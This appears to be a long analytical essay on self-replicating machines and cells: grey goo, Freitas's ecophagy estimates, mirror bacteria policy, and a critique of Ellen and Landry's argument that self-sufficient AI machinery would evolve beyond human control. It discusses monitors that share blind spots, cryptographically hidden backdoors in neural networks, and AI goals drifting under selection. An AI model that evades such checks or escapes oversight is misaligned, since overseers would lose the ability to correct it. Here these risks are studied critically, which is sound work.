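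A cell's closure, like a machine's, depends on what its surroundings provide. Freitas and Merkle describe an experiment from the 1960s in which the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA, 4,500 units long, in a test tube. He kept adding the building blocks of RNA and the enzyme that copies it. Within 70 generations, mutants 220 units long had replaced the original. They replicated very quickly, but they had lost the instructions for making the enzyme and could not survive outside the tube.

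Engineered cells can have the same weakness. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other cell known to grow on its own in a laboratory. It needs a rich broth because it can't make many of its own ingredients. Its makers also had to put its synthetic DNA into an existing cell. In 2019 researchers in Israel altered *E. coli* to take all its carbon from carbon dioxide, but they still had to supply a chemical for energy.

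On a looser definition, engineered organisms already survive without human help. Ecologists who surveyed roadsides in North Dakota in 2010 found genetically modified oilseed rape at more than 200 sites. Some plants had a combination of added genes that no company sold, so the crop was probably breeding in the wild. But engineers had added only a gene or two, and the plants' ability to sustain themselves came from evolution.

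A bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth in less than two days. In reality, food soon runs out, and viruses and predators kill most of the cells. People have worried that self-replicating machines able to use almost any material as food, or microbes with almost no predators, might escape these limits.

### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build things by moving reactive molecules into position. These "assemblers" could make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

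The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A reaction involves several atoms at once, so he thought an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. Because the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would press a reactive molecule against the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. He cited enzymes and ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can build things. Smalley answered that these work in water, which limits what they can make.

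Ribosomes show that soft molecular machines can work in water, but not whether the hard, diamond-like machines Drexler had in mind are possible. Researchers have since used microscope tips to make and break individual chemical bonds, so mechanical control of a reaction is possible. But these instruments are slow and vastly larger than the molecules they move. Drexler's design for a molecular arm, which nobody has built, has about 4 million atoms and would make a million placements a second.

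By 2004 Drexler thought the fear of grey goo had distorted the debate about nanotechnology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, in which they argue that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with machines that can't replicate themselves. In such a factory, the molecular tools stay fixed in place and receive purified chemicals and instructions from outside. The factory could still make a second factory when people told it to, so production could grow exponentially, but none of its tools could work outside it.

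A free-living replicator would have to find and digest its own food, generate power and carry a full set of instructions, all of which would be useless in a factory. Drexler and Phoenix therefore concluded that a runaway replicator could come only from a deliberate and difficult engineering project. This is a good reason not to expect one by accident, but someone could still set out to build one. Drexler and Phoenix considered deliberate abuse of the technology a more serious danger than grey goo.

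### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly self-copying molecular machines could convert the living world into copies of themselves. He assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms, roughly the mass of the smallest living cell, that could copy itself in 100 seconds. It would be made mostly of carbon and would get both its material and its energy from living things, since ordinary rock contains little carbon and hardly any usable energy.

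Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 trillion tonnes. Carbon makes up 23 per cent of that, enough to build about 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine would reach that mass in just over two hours.

Several things would slow these machines down. If released in one place and carried by the wind, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, though releasing them in many places would shorten this. Some elements are also scarce in living things, and in the designs that Freitas examined, a shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

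Waste heat sets a more general limit. Freitas estimated that making a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules, and calculated how long the last doubling must take if the Earth is to stay below a given temperature:

shortest last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat radiated at that temperature − sunlight absorbed)

If the planet warmed by only 4 degrees, the last doubling would take about 20 months. Freitas considered this plenty of time to notice the machines and stop them.

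However, his figure for the heat seems too high. The times he gives imply that the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter on Earth. But he also says that burning all of that matter would release only about 10²³ joules, and that less than a quarter of it could become machines. If half the machines are made in the last doubling, that doubling releases about 6 × 10²² joules, and the times shrink almost ninefold.

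| Warming of the Earth | Last doubling, Freitas's figure | Last doubling, counting only the machines made |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 20 months | 2 months |
| 19 degrees | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 39 degrees | 7 weeks | 6 days |
| 92 degrees | 12 days | under 2 days |

The correction leaves much less time to respond, but the heat from fast replicators would still make them easy to notice. On Freitas's assumptions, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would produce enough heat to warm the Earth by 19 degrees when they made up only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. Replicators would have to grow slowly to stay hidden, but Freitas estimated that they would also have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace plant regrowth.

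McCluskey objected that machines could destroy living things without turning them all into more machines, which might let destruction spread ten times as fast as the heat limit suggests. He also doubted that detection is the hardest part, since AIDS and wildfires are easy to detect but hard to stop. A mailing-list post, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, adds that temperature monitoring might miss replicators that spread widely before they begin to multiply.

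One of Freitas's own scenarios supports these doubts. He considered airborne replicators that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They could go from blocking 1 per cent of the world's sunlight, the point at which instruments would first detect them, to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. He still thought people could cope, but only if a fleet of defensive machines was already stationed at a million sites, which is a large assumption because those machines are as hypothetical as the replicators.

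Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, along with satellite monitoring and research into defences. He did not want to stop molecular nanotechnology as a whole. Freitas and Merkle later argued that trying to stop it would fail, and would mainly delay the responsible groups who might develop the defences. Biologists have since tried to make a similar distinction between a dangerous organism and the useful molecules related to it.

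### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that nobody has made such an organism and that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

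In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape. Immune systems detect bacteria this way, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. The scientists argued that if these defences failed to recognise a mirror bacterium, it might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species.

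Most existing antibiotics would not work either, because they too have to fit their targets. The WHO expects researchers could develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but doubts that anyone could protect every affected species.

Reversed molecules would also handicap a mirror bacterium, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists behind the warning think it could still find enough to eat, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. It is uncertain how well it would grow on those nutrients outside a laboratory, and it would be far less dangerous if it depended on special food.

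Critics think the warning neglects other defences. One of them, Dr Perrin, wanted more discussion of how immune systems could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many drugs are available (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). Immune systems react to damaged tissue as well as to microbes' molecules, so they might detect a mirror bacterium before long. Experiments with harmless mirror molecules can test parts of the argument, but a complete test would need a living mirror bacterium, which scientists have been warned not to make.

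The blog essay *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* compares the warning to earlier alarms about recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, when people called for bans and the predicted disasters never happened. The comparison is a useful reminder that imagined dangers can hold back valuable research. But those organisms had ordinary molecules and natural enemies, so we can infer little from their record about microbes that might have neither. We would also seem to lose little by being cautious here, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without mirror bacteria.

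Researchers are still far from making a mirror organism. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, notes that laboratories have built several mirror components, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. They have not built a complete mirror genome or the full set of proteins that a cell needs. Nor has anyone assembled an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. The concern, BBC Science Focus explains, comes from simultaneous progress in making mirror components and in building cells from non-living parts.

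WHO expects mirror life to be at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a concentrated effort could take less than 10. These are expert guesses about research that many scientists now want to avoid, so when mirror life is created may depend as much on policy as on technical difficulty.

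Most decisions so far are recommendations. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference, the Spirit of Asilomar, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The UN board has called for agreed "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum.

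The strongest measure is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would require new legislation. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

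Governments also disagree with some scientists about how much to restrict. WHO says some scientists want to prevent the development of mirror ribosomes, which would come well before a complete mirror organism. Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines of this general kind, instead of sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, at a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow rule is easier to enforce and leaves most research on mirror molecules unrestricted, but it works only if the line is drawn early enough.

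### Cells and robots compared

| | Robots and factories | Engineered cells | Molecular assemblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Incomplete, since people still do much of the work | Complete in many natural bacteria, often weaker in heavily engineered ones | Complete only in theory |
| Doubling time | About a year, if fully automated | 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest natural bacteria | Minutes or less, in theory |
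| Control | People can find the machines and cut off their supplies | Very hard to recall after release | Depends on detection and on defences that don't exist |
| What exists now | Robots that help people make robots | Modified natural organisms, but none built from scratch | Instruments that move single atoms |

The doubling times are not directly comparable, because the fastest bacteria have plenty of ready-made food. But even bacteria that took a day to double would grow hundreds of times faster than an industrial economy.

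Cells are also much closer to self-sufficiency than robots are. An engineer can start with an organism that already has full closure and try to preserve it, whereas a robot builder has to create closure across thousands of industries. Not all engineered cells keep this advantage, since xenobots still need people to supply loose frog cells.

Cells can make chemicals and materials, but they can't do most of what an industrial economy does, such as operating a power grid or making computer chips. They could therefore replace only part of the supply chain that AI needs.

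A dangerous microbe would need no intelligence to escape human control. A robot economy would probably take years to build, at sites that people could see and disconnect, while a single laboratory could release a microbe that nobody could retrieve. Designers can make replicators depend on something that only people supply, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 oppose creating them even with such safeguards.

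## Copying errors and natural selection

The virus RNA in Spiegelman's test tube grew shorter because it met the three conditions for natural selection. Its copies differed (variation), each copy resembled the strand it came from (inheritance), and shorter strands multiplied faster (differences in reproduction). Anything that meets these conditions evolves, whether or not it is alive. If self-reproducing machines met them, later generations might stop doing what the first generation was designed to do.

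### Which conditions machines would meet

Machines built on von Neumann's scheme would inherit changes to their description, because each machine passes its description on to the next. They would mostly not pass on damage to their bodies. A robot with a bent arm does not lead to more robots with bent arms, because the factory works from a design on file. Some tools, however, pass on their flaws. A traditional lathe cuts a thread by following its own lead screw, so an error in that screw reappears in every screw it cuts, including the lead screws of new lathes. Engineers stop such errors from building up by measuring parts against an independent standard, such as the wavelength of light.

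Which machines reproduce most would depend on how they divide resources. If every factory spends its own output on copies of itself, the fastest copiers become the most common. If a central planner orders 10,000 robots of one model and none of another, the planner's choice determines which model becomes more common, much as a breeder's choices shape the traits of cattle.

Designers have more control over variation than over the other conditions for natural selection. Gershenson and Čejková distinguish standard replicators, which build copies of themselves, from "evo-replicators", which also evolve by natural selection, and "maker-replicators", which also produce other goods. A self-copying factory would normally be a maker-replicator. Its owners would want exact copies, because a random change to a working factory is far more likely to break it than to improve it.

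A replicator built to evolve needs a design that often still works after a small change, but a random change to an instruction usually makes ordinary software crash or misbehave. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. He chose instructions that tolerated random changes and added copying errors on purpose. He started with a program of 80 instructions, and parasites with only 45 soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Self-copying programs can therefore evolve quickly in ways that nobody planned, but Ray had to set up the conditions for it.

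### How far error correction goes

Designers who want exact copies can come extremely close to getting them. A machine can calculate a 256-bit number, called a hash, from its software and compare it with the hash of each copy. A random error changes the hash unpredictably, so a corrupted copy has only one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of passing. Even if machines made 10³⁰ copies and every one contained an error,

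expected number of errors that slip through = 10³⁰ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷

A trillion machines that each copied their software once a second would take about 30 billion years to make 10³⁰ copies. For comparison, *E. coli* averages roughly one new mutation per thousand divisions.

Copying errors are only slightly harder to catch in a bigger population, because ten extra bits in the hash allow about a thousand times as many copies at the same risk of an undetected error. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* gives the general rule that a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount, even in a computer with a huge number of parts.

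Unreliable parts can also make a reliable whole. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, the researcher Anders Sandberg explained that if error-prone processes are below a certain error threshold, combining them gives a process with a much lower error rate. He thinks something similar might happen with AI. In the simplest case, three computers vote on each decision. If each is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

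3p² − 2p³

If each computer errs independently with probability p = 10 per cent, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three such groups is wrong 0.23 per cent of the time, and a vote among three of those larger groups, with 27 computers in all, is wrong 0.0016 per cent of the time. The threshold here is p = 50 per cent, above which voting increases the error rate.

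The formula assumes that the computers make mistakes independently. If a bug makes all 27 fail at once in one decision out of a thousand, adding more computers with the same bug cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent.

### Changes that exact copying preserves

A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the original, but not that the original is safe. An AI that learns alters its own program, and the altered version then passes every check because it is treated as the new original. If engineers or other machines redesign a robot, perhaps because copper ran short, the new design passes in the same way. Hardware wear can also cause problems while the software stays unchanged, as when a sensor drifts and a sound program acts on false readings.

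Machines can also behave in new ways when they interact, even without copying errors. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's. One charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 27 per cent more. The price of a textbook on flies rose to more than $23 million before anyone stepped in.

In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen accepts that machines can correct flipped bits, but argues that such correction does not carry over to higher levels, where it is much less clear what counts as an error. He gives the example of an attacker who tampers with a neural network so that it misbehaves only on certain inputs. In some cases, even inspectors who can see the whole network could not find such an input in any practical amount of time.

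This is good evidence that inspection can fail against a clever opponent. The attacker hides the fault with cryptography, so random variation would be much less likely to produce one that is so well hidden. But Ellen is right that a hash can't help here, and exact copying would spread a harmful change just as accurately as a useful one.

### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, think that changes of this kind would eventually kill everyone. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the material that something is made of. It applies to machinery that learns and makes all its own parts, so it does not cover today's AI. The argument has five steps:

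1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep remaking them.
2. Parts and programs vary, and those whose effects on their surroundings help to get them remade become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things.
4. No control system can track and correct all the effects that machines have on the world.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards what machines need, until humans cannot live in it.

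Suppose that one version of a mine's control program lets slightly more waste into a river, which makes the mine's metal cheaper to produce. Factories supplied by that mine build more equipment, including more computers running the same version. That version spreads because it pollutes more, even if nothing in the system has pollution as a goal.

Landry estimates that such a process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Ellen compares this with the 3.7 billion years between the first living things and the mass extinction that humans have begun, and gives several reasons why machines would be faster. They would start with existing functions that they could repurpose, and standard hardware would let code spread almost instantly. Hardware takes days to months to reproduce, while humans take decades. Conditions on Earth also suit machines less well than living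 things, so machines would have more to change.

These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but none of them leads to a figure of 500 years. The last one could also be a reason to expect a longer time, since a bigger change to the planet would take longer.

A simple calculation shows what the time depends on. Suppose that factories multiply like the machines in the earlier growth example, each making 0.8 of a copy a year, for a growth rate of 0.7. If each factory spends a twentieth of its output on keeping its surroundings safe for people, growth falls to 0.66. A variant that skips these precautions has an advantage, s, of 0.04 a year, and its numbers relative to the others grow as e^(st). If one factory in a billion is of this type at first, it makes up half the population after

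ln(10⁹) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 520 years

The result is close to Landry's estimate only by coincidence. With an advantage of 0.4 a year, the variant would take 52 years, and with 0.004 it would take 5,200. The same formula works for a population of constant size if s is the difference in how fast the two types replace themselves.

Selection also matters less if the first machines never limit their growth for people's sake. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years could make the Earth too hot for people within a couple of decades through its waste heat alone. Landry and Ellen's argument adds most if the first machines do limit their growth, because selection might remove that restraint.

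### Design against selection

The need to remake worn parts need not lead to much selection, because a factory can remake them from a master design, which removes any accumulated variation. If the factory replaces every part within 20 years, a variant with a growth advantage of 0.04 a year can increase by a factor of only 2.2 relative to the others before it disappears.

In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, one critic makes a broader version of this point, arguing that an AI with humane goals would notice the drift Ellen describes and choose to do something else. Deliberate design is also much faster than natural selection, since a designer can update every machine in a day.

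Ellen answers that designers deal only with the effects they measure and model, whereas selection acts through every physical effect a machine has. Engineers invented the camera far faster than the eye evolved, but a camera can't heal or clean itself. This is an advantage of selection, but eyes took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while a designer who noticed that cameras were getting dirty would only need to add a wiper.

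The master design is harder to protect than the machines built from it. A mistaken change to it would reach every machine, and so would a change to the program that evaluates designs. Competition between designers would also make selection stronger. If several machine economies competed for ore and energy, each would look for ways to grow faster, and the most successful designs would spread. This search would produce much better variants than random errors could.

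A commenter called Dakara cites human birth rates as evidence that natural selection does not always prevail. People are having fewer children than they did in the twentieth century, although selection favors having more. This shows that culture can override selection for a few generations. It is weak evidence about the longer run, because people who still want large families will leave more descendants.

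The appeal to design is a good response to concerns about blind drift within one well-run system, but not to concerns about competition between systems that design themselves.

### Machines that check one another

Dakara also suggests several ways for an AI to guard its own goals, in an exchange under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's summary of the argument. The AI could have 100 layers of defence, or monitors that vote on whether other monitors have gone wrong. It could also split itself into 100 parts, let only one part learn at a time, and require all the others to approve what that part proposes.

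If 100 layers each independently missed one harmful change in ten, all of them would miss the same change only once in 10¹⁰⁰ cases. But the layers might share a blind spot, and if it covered one harmful change in a million, the combined failure rate would be one in a million. Dakara's proposal to make the monitors different from one another would help, but they would still share some assumptions about what counts as harm.

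Landry's example is the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024 because workers had not put the panel's bolts back. Two fatal crashes had already brought closer scrutiny of the model. He concludes that failures happen wherever nobody thought to look. The case shows that layers of inspection can all miss the same simple mistake. But airlines then grounded similar aircraft and checked their bolts, so the failure did not lead to a permanent loss of control. Landry would reply that one mistake by a very powerful AI might leave nobody to make such checks.

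Ellen adds that inspection takes time, and new code can have effects before the inspector has finished. The machines could first test each change in isolation, as software companies do, although some effects appear only in real use. Testing also slows a system down, so a system with competitors would be under pressure to test less.

Both sides accept that machines can copy data almost perfectly, but they disagree about whether checking can keep an AI's goals stable while it learns. Neither side has evidence from a system remotely like the one they are debating.

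### One system, on Earth or elsewhere

A single system in charge of all machinery would have no outside rivals, so selection between economies would stop. Dakara thinks the first superintelligent AI would prevent others from being built, and could merge its own subsystems into one if they were at risk of diverging. Landry finds it hard to imagine a complex learning machine without parts, and parts can differ in ways that affect how often they are copied.

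The cells of the human body cooperate and carry almost the same genes, but some still mutate and multiply in ways that harm the body. Petillo uses cancer as an analogy for this reason, and leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse than an immune system at suppressing such variants.

Animals provide some evidence that control can keep up as a system grows. Elephants have many times more cells than people and live for decades, but they do not get cancer more often. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. Larger animals evidently evolved better controls. The comparison is less reassuring about long periods, because an elephant's controls only have to last for one lifetime.

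The machines could also avoid conflict by leaving. Dakara suggests that an AI could help people for a short time and then travel to a distant galaxy, or destroy itself. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines in space would eventually have far more energy than machines on Earth.

Ellen compares expecting the machines to leave to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population doesn't make decisions as a group, so if some machines left, others would stay, and those that saved the cost of leaving could reproduce faster. This is a strong answer for a population of independent machines. A single system could order its parts to leave, but whether they all did would again depend on whether it could control them.

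### Whether different needs lead to conflict

Ellen infers a conflict between machines and people from the different physical conditions that suit hardware and human bodies. People need to live near room temperature throughout their lives, while chips tolerate a much wider range and take extreme heat and poisonous chemicals to make. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo calls the incompatibility between machines and living things uncontroversial, citing the conditions in factories that make silicon wafers.

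A machine can need a furnace at 1,400 degrees without needing its surroundings to be that hot, just as a person whose body has to stay at 37 degrees can live in Norway. Chip factories keep the heat and poisons inside sealed equipment, and thousands of people work in their clean rooms at an ordinary indoor temperature.

Competition in nature is often strongest between species with the same needs. Two kinds of finch that eat the same seeds, for example, compete more than a finch and a woodpecker do. Machines and people would probably conflict over what they both use, such as land, fresh water and sunlight, and over waste heat.

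People who poison their surroundings harm themselves, which gives them a reason to stop, but machines have different needs and could keep running in air that nobody could breathe. Petillo uses this difference to answer Dakara's objection that humans are unpredictable too and might also destroy the natural world.

Ellen makes the same point about India, where most Hindus do not eat cows even though they could. He replies that cows need nearly the same environment as people, so people who look after their own environment also look after the cows'. Machines that looked after their own environment would not also be looking after ours.

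Machines would have no need of their own to keep the air breathable, but they would also have no general need to make it unbreathable. Whether they made it unbreathable would depend on what they gained from doing so. Ellen has conceded that the argument would apply only to a limited extent, if at all, to bioengineered creatures that did AI's work, because they would share more of our needs.

### How much control is enough

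Petillo's summary divides the argument into eight premises and a conclusion. He and Ellen agree that the fifth premise is the main point of dispute. According to this premise, the control an AI would need to keep its goals is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available" to any system. The sequence introduction, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, therefore calls it impossible in principle to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life.

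Petillo does not try to prove the premise. When a reader asked where the proof was, Ellen replied that it uses unfamiliar analytical language and that people first have to understand the overall argument. Petillo has read some of the supporting work on control theory and found the logic too complex to follow. The central claim therefore depends on a proof that Petillo, though sympathetic to the argument, can't vouch for.

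Landry appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property (apart from trivial properties that all programs have or all lack). Landry adds that no program could do so even approximately, or in a useful amount of time, but the theorem establishes neither claim. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe in some defined sense, or running only programs with such a proof. Landry replies that an AI that keeps learning could turn into any program. That would be true only if nobody limited what it could learn, so his conclusion depends on assuming a design without such limits.

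Petillo offers a compact version of the dispute:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent a measures how quickly the AI's power of control grows with capability, and b measures how quickly the number of things it has to control grows. For an AI with capability 2, y is −4 if a = 2 and b = 3, and +4 if a = 3 and b = 2. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on which exponent is larger, and nobody has measured either.

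Ellen expects b to be larger because the number of possible interactions rises steeply as a system gains parts. A thousand parts can form about 500,000 pairs, and vastly more groups of three or more. But engineers limit interactions. If each part can affect only ten others, only 5,000 pairs can interact. The limit is never perfect, since parts also affect each other through heat, vibration and shared power supplies.

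Petillo also compares the world to three bodies in orbit around one another, where tiny errors grow until prediction fails. Yet engineers control the James Webb Space Telescope in such a situation. It circles a point where the pulls of the Sun and Earth balance in an unstable way, and it would drift off if left alone. Its operators keep it in place by firing the thrusters briefly every few weeks, even though they cannot predict its uncorrected path years ahead.

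They do know which quantities to measure, but Petillo's *Lenses of Control* explains why that may not always be true. Aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes, which they think about all the time, but they have put much less effort into how cheap flying affects society and the climate. An AI that changed the whole world would have many more side effects like these, and they could in turn change the AI.

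Even so, control does not have to be complete. If the system finds and removes a variant with advantage s at rate c, the variant's relative numbers grow as e^((s − c)t), so it spreads only if s exceeds c. A variant with an advantage of 0.04 a year dies out if the system catches it in less than 25 years on average.

Ellen's best answer is that checks remove the variants they can detect and leave the others to multiply, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. For those variants, c may be close to zero. But a change that makes the Earth uninhabitable cannot stay hard to detect forever. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless for more than 40 years, until chemists realised in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and the layer has begun to recover. People missed the danger for decades, as Ellen would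 expect, but still corrected it in time. An AI could do the same if its goals had not changed by then.

### Competition and time

Dakara and Petillo ended their exchange by agreeing that people should investigate how strong the opposing forces are. That is a sensible conclusion, but it falls well short of showing that control is impossible. The argument still supports a weaker claim. Where many self-sufficient machines compete and can alter their own designs, those that devote fewer resources to human needs will tend to become more common unless something removes them fast enough. This tendency might be too weak to matter for a very long time in a single system that rebuilds its machines from protected designs.

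Any safeguard with a fixed yearly chance of failing permanently is still more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the safeguard has a 39 per cent chance of failing within 500 years and will almost certainly fail within 10,000. But the yearly chance could fall as control improves. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the safeguard would have about an 82 per cent chance of never failing.

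## How people could lose control

Control here means that people can stop a system, or change what it does, without giving up more than they are willing to lose. People could lose control of technology while they still do most of its work, and they might keep control even after it can run without them. Landry and Ellen's argument, however, starts from machinery that already needs nothing from people.

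### Four cases

| | People can stop it | People can't stop it, or can't afford to |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on people | A car | A power grid |
| Sustains itself | Livestock, or a lunar factory with an off switch | An invasive species |

A car needs people to fuel and repair it, and its driver can stop it at any moment. A power grid depends on people just as much, and its operators could shut it down within minutes. But water pumps, hospitals and food warehouses would soon begin to fail, so no government would leave it off for long.

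Cattle feed themselves, heal and breed with little help, yet farmers decide which animals breed and when they die. People could keep similar control over a self-copying lunar factory with an off switch, as long as every factory built a working switch into its copies. Australia's wild rabbits have no equivalent of an off switch. A landowner released about two dozen in 1859, and within decades they had overrun much of the continent. In 1950 government scientists released a virus that at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but the survivors passed on their resistance, and Australia still has wild rabbits.

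We can't tell whether people control a system just from knowing whether it sustains itself. But self-sufficiency changes what happens when people do nothing. A power grid stops if everyone abandons it, while rabbits left alone multiply. People who want fewer rabbits have to take action that works nearly everywhere. Farmers can control cattle partly because they are much smarter than cattle, an advantage people might not have over AI.

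### Butler's clover

Samuel Butler suggested in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, published in June 1863, that machines might come to dominate people without ever learning to reproduce on their own. He thought people might become the machines' servants, but he did not think this would necessarily be bad for them. As *The Next Evolution* explains, he expected the machines to look after people well, at least while the machines relied on them for maintenance and reproduction.

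In *Erewhon*, Butler compares machines with clover to explain how people could lose control without machines wanting anything. A bumblebee visits red clover for nectar and carries pollen by accident. An engineer improves a steam engine to make money, and the improved engine has more "descendants" than the old one. Butler's narrator quotes a writer who adds that people would die within weeks if all their machines and tools vanished, so they could not give up machines, just as bees could not give up flowers.

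The comparison explains well how machines could multiply through people, but it leaves out that people can agree to stop building them, while bees cannot agree to stop visiting clover. In the novel, the Erewhonians make such an agreement and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. According to *The Next Evolution*, Butler thought people could probably control the evolution of machines only by giving up technological development altogether.

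### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a broader claim in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in English in 1964. "Technique has become autonomous," he wrote, using "technique" to mean efficient methods of every kind, including machines, bureaucracy and advertising. These methods depend on one another, so changing one forces changes in many others. Ellul argued that people usually end up with the most efficient method, even though they think they are choosing.

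Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, developed the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asked "What governs?" instead of the usual political question, "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether technology imposes requirements that apply no matter who is in office.

He described two ways people could lose control of technology. One is the technological imperative, in which existing technology forces later decisions. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Autonomous Technology*, gives the example of nuclear power. A country that has built a nuclear plant has to store the waste, even if its voters have since turned against nuclear power. The other is reverse adaptation, which Mars Hill Audio describes as adjusting human ends to suit the available means. For instance, a space agency that has built a large rocket may start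 looking for missions that need one.

Winner agreed with Ellul that nobody has a firm grasp on society's choices about technology, but he criticised Ellul for ignoring human agency. In Winner's view, people let technology get out of hand, which implies that they could have done otherwise and might still be able to.

Both of Winner's mechanisms make a technology harder to stop or change. They help explain why people cannot do without a power grid that they built and still operate. Neither mechanism requires a machine that can make its own parts.

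### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, who counts people among the parts of the technosphere, goes further than Winner. In *Technosphere* (2023), he calls the system "effectively autonomous", meaning largely beyond human control. In an interview with Hörl, he accepts that people control technology locally, but says that on a large scale each person is "like a molecule in a wave".

One of his examples is the power grid. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, a debate between the scholars Gabrielle Hecht and Paul Edwards, includes a defence of this example. When part of the grid fails, many people and automatic devices restore it, so the grid repairs itself "as if it were autonomous". Nobody has to understand the whole grid or care about its survival. Repair crews want wages, customers want light, and politicians want to be re-elected.

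Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, sets out six rules for how people and large technology affect each other:

- **Inaccessibility:** large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in it.
- **Impotence:** most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- **Control:** a person cannot control a system that has more kinds of behaviour than the person has.
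- **Reciprocity:** a person can interact directly only with systems of about human size.
- **Performance:** most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running.
- **Provision:** the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and work.

The rule of control draws on the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In the simplest case, every kind of disturbance needs a different response, and then

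number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

An operator with 10 responses who faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance cannot limit the system to fewer than 100 outcomes, but a control room full of specialists has many more responses. People also rarely need to reduce the outcomes to one. For example, a driver doesn't care where each piston is, as long as the car goes where it should.

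The last two rules matter more for machines that might do without people. The rule of provision protects people because of the rule of performance, since the technosphere has to keep people alive if it depends on their work. Butler's machines look after their servants for the same reason. Horses once had similar protection. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities relied on them, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had replaced them. Unlike horses, people own the farms and can vote, so they would not lose everything along with their jobs. It is less clear whether ownership and votes would be enough to protect them on their own.

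### What "autonomous" leaves out

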